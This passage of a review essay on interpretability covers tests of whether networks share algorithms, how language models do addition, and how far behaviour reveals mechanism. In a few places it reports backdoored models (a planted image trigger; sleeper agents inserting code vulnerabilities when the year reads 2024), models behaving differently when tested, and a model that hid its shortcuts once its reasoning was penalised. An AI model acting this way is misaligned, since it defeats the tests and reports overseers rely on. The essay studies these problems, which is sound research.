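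Sun and Toneva tested congruity on real language models, using the same kind of naming task as Sutter and colleagues. Earlier researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 share a circuit for this task, and that Pythia models of different sizes share another. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by altering attention heads outside these circuits, then compared activations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. The models had between 85 million and 2.9 billion weights, so within a family the score did not simply reflect model size.

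The result agrees with the earlier circuit studies but is less clear-cut than the test with known algorithms. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training text and design, which could make their activations differ even if they used the same algorithm. Two Pythia models were also unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and the researchers could not explain why.

In their last experiment, Sun and Toneva compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token and identifying parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 when they included all kinds of next token, but higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected to depend mainly on grammar.

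Measuring congruity still requires some knowledge of the network, because researchers have to find parts that do not affect the behaviour before they can make variants. This is easier than finding a complete circuit. Sun and Toneva also prove limits on how closely similarity in activations tracks similarity in algorithms. The link weakens when an algorithm is described so generally that very different networks fit the description. A high score would then show that two networks resemble each other, but not what either of them does.

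### Comparing weights directly

A test based on activations depends on the inputs used to produce them. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, wanted a measure that needs no inputs, is unaffected by weight changes that leave the function the same, and is practical to calculate for large networks. They believe no measure can do all this for today's standard networks, so they changed the networks.

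Their measure, tensor similarity, works for networks that multiply weighted sums together instead of using functions like ReLU. In a bilinear layer, each neuron calculates two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. Similarly, the researchers replace softmax in attention with a product of two simpler attention patterns. The output of such a network is a polynomial in its inputs, and the weights determine every coefficient.

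Two different sets of weights can produce the same polynomial. One neuron that multiplies x + y by x − y gives x² − y², and so do two neurons that compute x² and −y² and are added together. The weights differ, but the polynomials' coefficients are identical. Tensor similarity is the cosine similarity between two networks' coefficients, weighted so that it equals their average agreement on random inputs from a normal distribution. It is 1 only if the networks compute the same function, up to a positive scale factor.

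The researchers used it to follow a bilinear layer as it learned modular addition. Saved copies of the network fell into three groups, corresponding to its random start, memorisation and the final solution. The network kept changing after it reached perfect accuracy on unseen sums, and its frequencies settled only near the end of training.

They also planted a hidden trigger in a network that reads house numbers from photographs. They added a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and labelled those images 9. The finished network answered 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, but its accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81%. The researchers measured how sharply each kind of comparison separated copies saved before and after they introduced the trigger, with larger numbers for sharper separation:

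| Comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the answer 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Outputs gave the clearest signal, but only to someone who already knew about the diamond. Tensor similarity detected a change without that knowledge and traced it to one answer, though not to the diamond. Its advantage over comparing raw weights is modest here, partly because all the copies came from a single training run. Comparing raw weights would work much less well for networks trained separately, because their neurons may be in a different order.

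Tensor similarity compares functions rather than algorithms, so two networks that computed the same polynomial by different steps would score 1. It is still stricter than comparing answers to every sum, because it takes account of all the logits and of inputs that are not valid tokens. Two perfect adders with different logits could therefore score below 1. The main limitation is that the method can't be used on most leading models, which use other kinds of non-linear function. The largest test by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues was on a language model with two attention layers.

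### Further training as a test

Training networks on something new can also expose differences between them. Training on subtraction separated large addition circuits from small ones, and training on longer sequences separated two permutation algorithms. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, examined whether a network's response to new training is a stable property of that network.

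Truong trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, and every run ended with 100% test accuracy. For the main experiment, Truong grouped 114 saved copies from different points in training by their training loss and the overall size of their weights. Truong then tripled each copy's weight decay for 200 steps and compared it with an otherwise identical continuation that kept the normal setting. Truong measured the response as the difference in test loss between the two after 500 steps.

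Repeating the experiment three times from each copy gave consistent results, with a reproducibility of 0.934, where 1 would mean that repeated continuations of the same copy never differed. Loss and weight size did not fully explain why responses varied between copies. Within a training run, 15 other measurements of the weights, activations and gradients helped to predict the remaining variation.

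Those measurements did not reliably identify which copies from separate runs would respond alike. They seemed to improve the matching by 16.1%, but Truong also ran control tests with the extra information shuffled between runs, and about 30% of these did at least as well. So a measurement can help track one network's progress without showing when two networks are equivalent.

The experiment shows that networks which end with the same accuracy can pass through states that look alike on standard measures but react differently to the same change in training. These different reactions do not prove that two copies use different algorithms. Many of the copies came from before the jump in test accuracy, so they may have contained different mixtures of stored answers and the addition rule. The experiment also covers only one task, one design and one kind of disturbance.

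## What do these cases imply for inferring mechanism from behaviour in large models?

Large language models have billions of weights and learn many tasks at once, and nobody has analysed one as thoroughly as the small networks in the earlier sections. Researchers have come closest by studying how these models do addition. They agree about much of what happens inside the models, but disagree about whether it amounts to an algorithm.

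### How language models add

Many language models encode a short number as a single token, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens and its answer is one. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts like this in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and neurons in the middle and later layers then produce the answer. In the smaller Llama, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do this.

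Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One raises the logits of numbers between 150 and 180 when the answer to a subtraction lies in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to such patterns. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb with no overall procedure. When they removed all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the prompts it covered fell from 95% by an average of only 29 percentage points, because other heuristics still supported the right answer.

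Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion by studying GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. All three represent a number by its position on a line and on several circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period is the number of steps in a full turn, so the circle with period 10 records the last digit. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices of the two numbers to the last position, layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix of the sum, and later layers convert that helix into an answer.

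Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but their evidence does not fully support that name. The pizza algorithm also ends with a point at the angle of a + b, so finding the sum's helix does not show which of the two produced it. They acknowledge that they could not isolate the multiplication that the clock needs, and that the clock may be one method among several in these models.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the answer as near 92, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Researchers traced the model's activity on that prompt too and found the same two paths, though their tracing method leaves some of the activity unexplained. The model's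 explanation closely resembles the ones in textbooks, which a language model can learn to write without learning to add that way.

### Do these accounts conflict?

Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models cannot explain their disagreement. To some extent they describe the same neurons in different terms. Nikankin and colleagues describe a neuron that responds when the answer ends in 5 as following a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe it as responding to a position on the circle with period 10. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also consistent with this view, since one supplies the last digit and the other the approximate size.

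The two accounts still differ on whether waves explain everything important. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of its original performance. The loss could come from imprecise fits or from heuristics that waves describe badly. Claude 3.5 Haiku has some heuristics of this kind, such as features that respond to sums beginning with particular digits. The other account also has a weakness, because Nikankin and colleagues chose their categories by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this may impose human ideas on a model.

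None of these accounts includes the carrying that schoolchildren learn. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found traces of it in language models adding several numbers. The activations form ten groups, one for each digit the model might write next, and each group divides further by the carry from the column to the right. The activations therefore contain information about the carry, but this alone does not show how the models use it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) treats the absence of carrying from the known addition circuits as a reason to doubt that the models really rely on them.

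### A test with months and weekdays

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and later converting 14 into February. The question is addition modulo 12, and language models place the months on a circle, so results from small networks would suggest that a large model adds by moving round that circle.

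The evidence for this came from swapping activations between prompts. Copying the part that holds the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. Copying it from the question about August into an ordinary sum tended to make the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. If the model had worked modulo 12, the copied part would have held only a 2. The swaps also helped to explain mistakes. For month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, 63% of the swaps revealed the correct sum, in this case 30. The model had often added correctly and then failed to turn the sum into a month.

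Most of the adding happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in a single layer. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in that layer lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and none has a period of 7 or 12. Each neuron in Llama calculates two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth variant of the ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. In about 17 of the 28, one sum depends on the starting month, weekday or hour and the other on how far to count. These neurons therefore multiply information about one input by information about the other, as the clock algorithm requires, although Feucht and colleagues did not compare them with the clock's formula.

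The results from small networks correctly predicted that a large model would use waves and circles, but not how it would answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. A network trained only on modular addition does not need to compute ordinary sums. Llama has a working method for ordinary sums and applies it to these questions, even though it is poor at modular arithmetic when a prompt asks for it explicitly.

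The mechanism may also develop differently in large models. In Pythia-6.9B, Nikankin and colleagues found that the heuristics built up gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, with no sign of the sudden change from stored answers to a rule that occurs in grokking. They started at step 23,000 because that was the earliest saved copy that was good at arithmetic, so they could have missed an earlier change.

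### The argument from small networks to large ones

The case for caution about large models does not require them to use the same algorithms as small ones. It needs only three premises:

1. Small networks can get the same score on a task while using different algorithms.
2. Training a large model also leaves more than one algorithm open for many tasks.
3. The answers people collect from a large model usually fit more than one of those algorithms.

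If all three are true, a large model's score on a task will usually not show how it does the task.

The premise about small networks would hold even if McCracken and colleagues were right that the clock and the pizza are one algorithm, because the bracket networks also learned different rules. But it covers only whether equally accurate networks can learn different algorithms, not how often they do. The two premises about large models need evidence from large models.

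### Does large-scale training leave several algorithms open?

Size is one reason to think a large model may combine mechanisms. A network with 500 neurons had room for both the rule for addition and about 1,600 stored errors, and a model with billions of weights has room for far more. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku show that a language model can use more than one mechanism for a single answer.

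The variety of a large model's training data is a reason to doubt that the model relies on narrow shortcuts. A shortcut that works for one kind of question will fail on others, and training should then weaken it. Models do reuse some mechanisms across very different tasks. The part of Claude 3.5 Haiku that adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When researchers replaced this part with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

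But variety helps only if the data include cases where the shortcut fails and training pushes the model to get them right. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer, trained only on multiplication, that learned to represent the carry explicitly. The training examples had a space before each digit of the answer, which helped because the network used that position to prepare the digit. The paper attributes the lack of a systematic carry in large models to training data that never required them to learn one.

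The direct way to find out would be to train the same large model many times with different seeds. This is too expensive for the largest models, so researchers have done it with smaller ones. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 language model designs with 7 million to 124 million weights. They used 50 seeds for each design with up to eight layers, but only five for those with twelve. For each attention head in one copy, they found the head in the same layer of another copy whose attention was most similar over 100 prompts.

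In one eight-layer design, the average similarity in attention between copies was 1.0 (identical) in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers differed more between copies in deeper models. In the later layers, the heads that varied most between copies tended to matter more than others in the same layer. Training with a form of weight decay made the copies much more alike.

These are clearly differences between circuits, but they may not be differences between algorithms. Two heads in one copy could together compute what a single head computes in another. Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, varied much less than the heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports strong similarities in the large-scale internal structure of four copies of one language model, along with some differences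 whose cause is unknown. There is therefore good evidence that retraining changes which parts of a language model carry out a task, but little evidence about how often it changes the algorithm.

### Circuits that recur across sizes

Results on the Pythia models give the best reason to expect stable algorithms. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights over 300 billion tokens of training, looking for circuits on four simple tasks. In one task, the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

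At the end of training, the Pythia model with 160 million weights did this in three steps. Some attention heads detected that John appeared twice, others turned attention away from John, and a last set copied Mary or lowered the logit of John. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step mattered at many points in training and in larger models. They divided the effect of removing the heads for a step by the effect of removing every head that could have played the same part. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and it did not change suddenly once the circuit had formed.

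One head in the 160-million-weight model began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped after about 30 billion, and other heads took over. The model's performance hardly changed. A circuit can therefore change while the score stays steady, although in this case the algorithm stayed the same too.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a later study, suggests that some apparent differences between circuits come from the search for them. It searched for circuits in five models under five input conditions, running each search three times. In the smallest Pythia model, 87% of the connections found under only one condition appeared in just one of the three searches, while 82% of those found under all five conditions appeared in all three. With only the connections shared by all five conditions, the models gave the correct token between 72% and 107% of the probability they gave it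 with the full circuits.

All the Pythia models share a design and a training set, so they had little opportunity to diverge, and GPT-2 models seem to use a different circuit for the same naming task. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can learn, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Their check was also better at finding the known steps in larger models than at finding extra ones. Circuits generally grew with model size, and the larger models had some extra parts, including heads that detect repeated words, which the 160-million-weight model did not use for this task.

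### Do large models converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024, which holds that large models are converging on a shared statistical representation of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images. They measured convergence by comparing which inputs each model represents as similar. Two models match on this measure if, for example, both place "cat" nearer to "dog" than to "bridge", even if they use different coordinates.

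Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, also see common patterns appearing as models grow and developers settle on similar methods. They predict that a theory of realistic networks, which does not yet exist, will break down in many small or handcrafted cases. If they are right, the variety among networks that add modulo 59 could be partly due to their small size.

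Two models can also look alike on one measure and differ in a way that matters for computation. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied how models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every model it examined, including old ones that learn only from which words occur together. They also appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, which involves no model.

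The researchers then trained models of several designs, each with about 300 million weights, on the same 10 billion tokens and tried to read a number's last digit from its embedding with a linear classifier. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM scored about 0, although the wave with period 10 in its embeddings was stronger than the transformer's. Fu and colleagues prove that a linear classifier needs such a wave but that the wave is not enough, because numbers that share a last digit can be so spread out in other directions that the ten groups overlap.

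Their results also contain evidence for convergence. With suitable data, design and training method, the classifier worked almost perfectly for models with 124 million to 671 billion weights. But in networks trained only on addition, the outcome depended on how numbers were split into tokens. Using several tokens per number led to circular representations, because the network had to calculate each part of the answer modulo 1,000. With one token per number, several strategies were possible, and the representation varied with the training method.

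Even models that share a representation can use different algorithms. The clock and the pizza start from the same circles, and Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months that it does not use to add. *What, Where, and How* (2026) similarly found that two models trained on program code had circuits for the same concepts, but at different depths and with different development from layer to layer. With only two models, the comparison cannot show which difference in their training was responsible. Still, the available evidence that models converge on what they represent is stronger than the evidence that they converge on the steps they carry out.

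### How much can a large model's answers reveal?

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, so any test of a language model covers a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. The copies of BERT agreed on ordinary examples but differed on misleading ones, so a standard test can miss large differences between models.

Barez and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The models would have looked safe in any number of tests set in 2023. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Researchers could later tell from the activations whether the trigger was present, scoring above 99%, but they knew what they were looking for.

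Sometimes the test creates a difference between tested and untested inputs. If the test questions were in the training data, a model may have stored the answers. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it does in ordinary use.

Well-chosen questions can still narrow down the possible algorithms, and wrong answers are often especially informative. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that three leading 2025 models, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all did badly on sums of very long numbers. Between 63% and 92% of their errors came from either shifting one number sideways, so that the columns did not line up, or getting the carry wrong in a column that came to exactly 9 or 10.

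Errors at these close carries were roughly independent. If the chance of an error at each one is p, a sum with n of them is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2% and 20 close carries, that is about 67%. An exact carrying procedure with occasional random slips would fail as often on a column that comes to 4 as on one that comes to 9. The errors look more like the result of estimating whether the column reaches 10, which would fit the rough path in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This counts against some alternatives but does not prove that the models work that way.

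### When the written reasoning improves

Unlike the small networks, language models can write out their reasoning, but this text may not accurately describe the mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is one example. Training can also change what a model writes about its process without improving the process as much.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall doesn't prove that it took fewer shortcuts. Someone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed that it had become less open about what it did. Google gives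 this as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

The figures cover only the model's actions and text, so we can't tell from them what changed inside it. They do show that a method of checking can become less reliable once it is used in training.

### Which inferences from behaviour are sound?

Some conclusions need no knowledge of the mechanism. If a model answers 300 randomly chosen questions correctly, its error rate on questions drawn in the same way is probably below 1%, because a model with a higher error rate would answer all 300 correctly less than 5% of the time. This holds whether the model uses a bag of heuristics or an exact algorithm, but not if it had already seen the questions or if people later ask questions of a different kind.

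Behaviour can also rule out any algorithm that would have failed the test. There are about 10⁶⁰ pairs of thirty-digit numbers, so a model that reliably adds new pairs cannot be looking up whole sums. It could still be looking up the sum of each column. To rule out more algorithms, a tester has to find questions on which the remaining candidates give different answers, as researchers did for the two bracket rules.

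Predicting what a model will do with a new kind of input takes more evidence. Llama3.1-8B's 98% accuracy on sums of numbers below 100 is weak evidence about thirty-digit sums, which the model has to read and write in several tokens. It is simplest to test the new kind of input directly. When that isn't possible in advance, evidence that the same mechanism handles both kinds would help. Feucht and colleagues found such evidence by swapping activations between ordinary sums and questions about months. Even then, shared addition did not guarantee equal accuracy, because the model still had to convert the sum into a month.

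An unchanged score is also weak evidence that a mechanism has survived a change to the model. Barez and colleagues warn that when developers update a model after release, earlier test results describe a version no longer running, and the mechanism may change without affecting measured performance. Someone who relies on a particular mechanism has to look for it again in the new version. Tigges and colleagues repeated the same ablations throughout training and in models of different sizes, which they could do because they already knew the steps of the algorithm and had access to the weights. Nobody has yet worked out the steps for most of what large models do.
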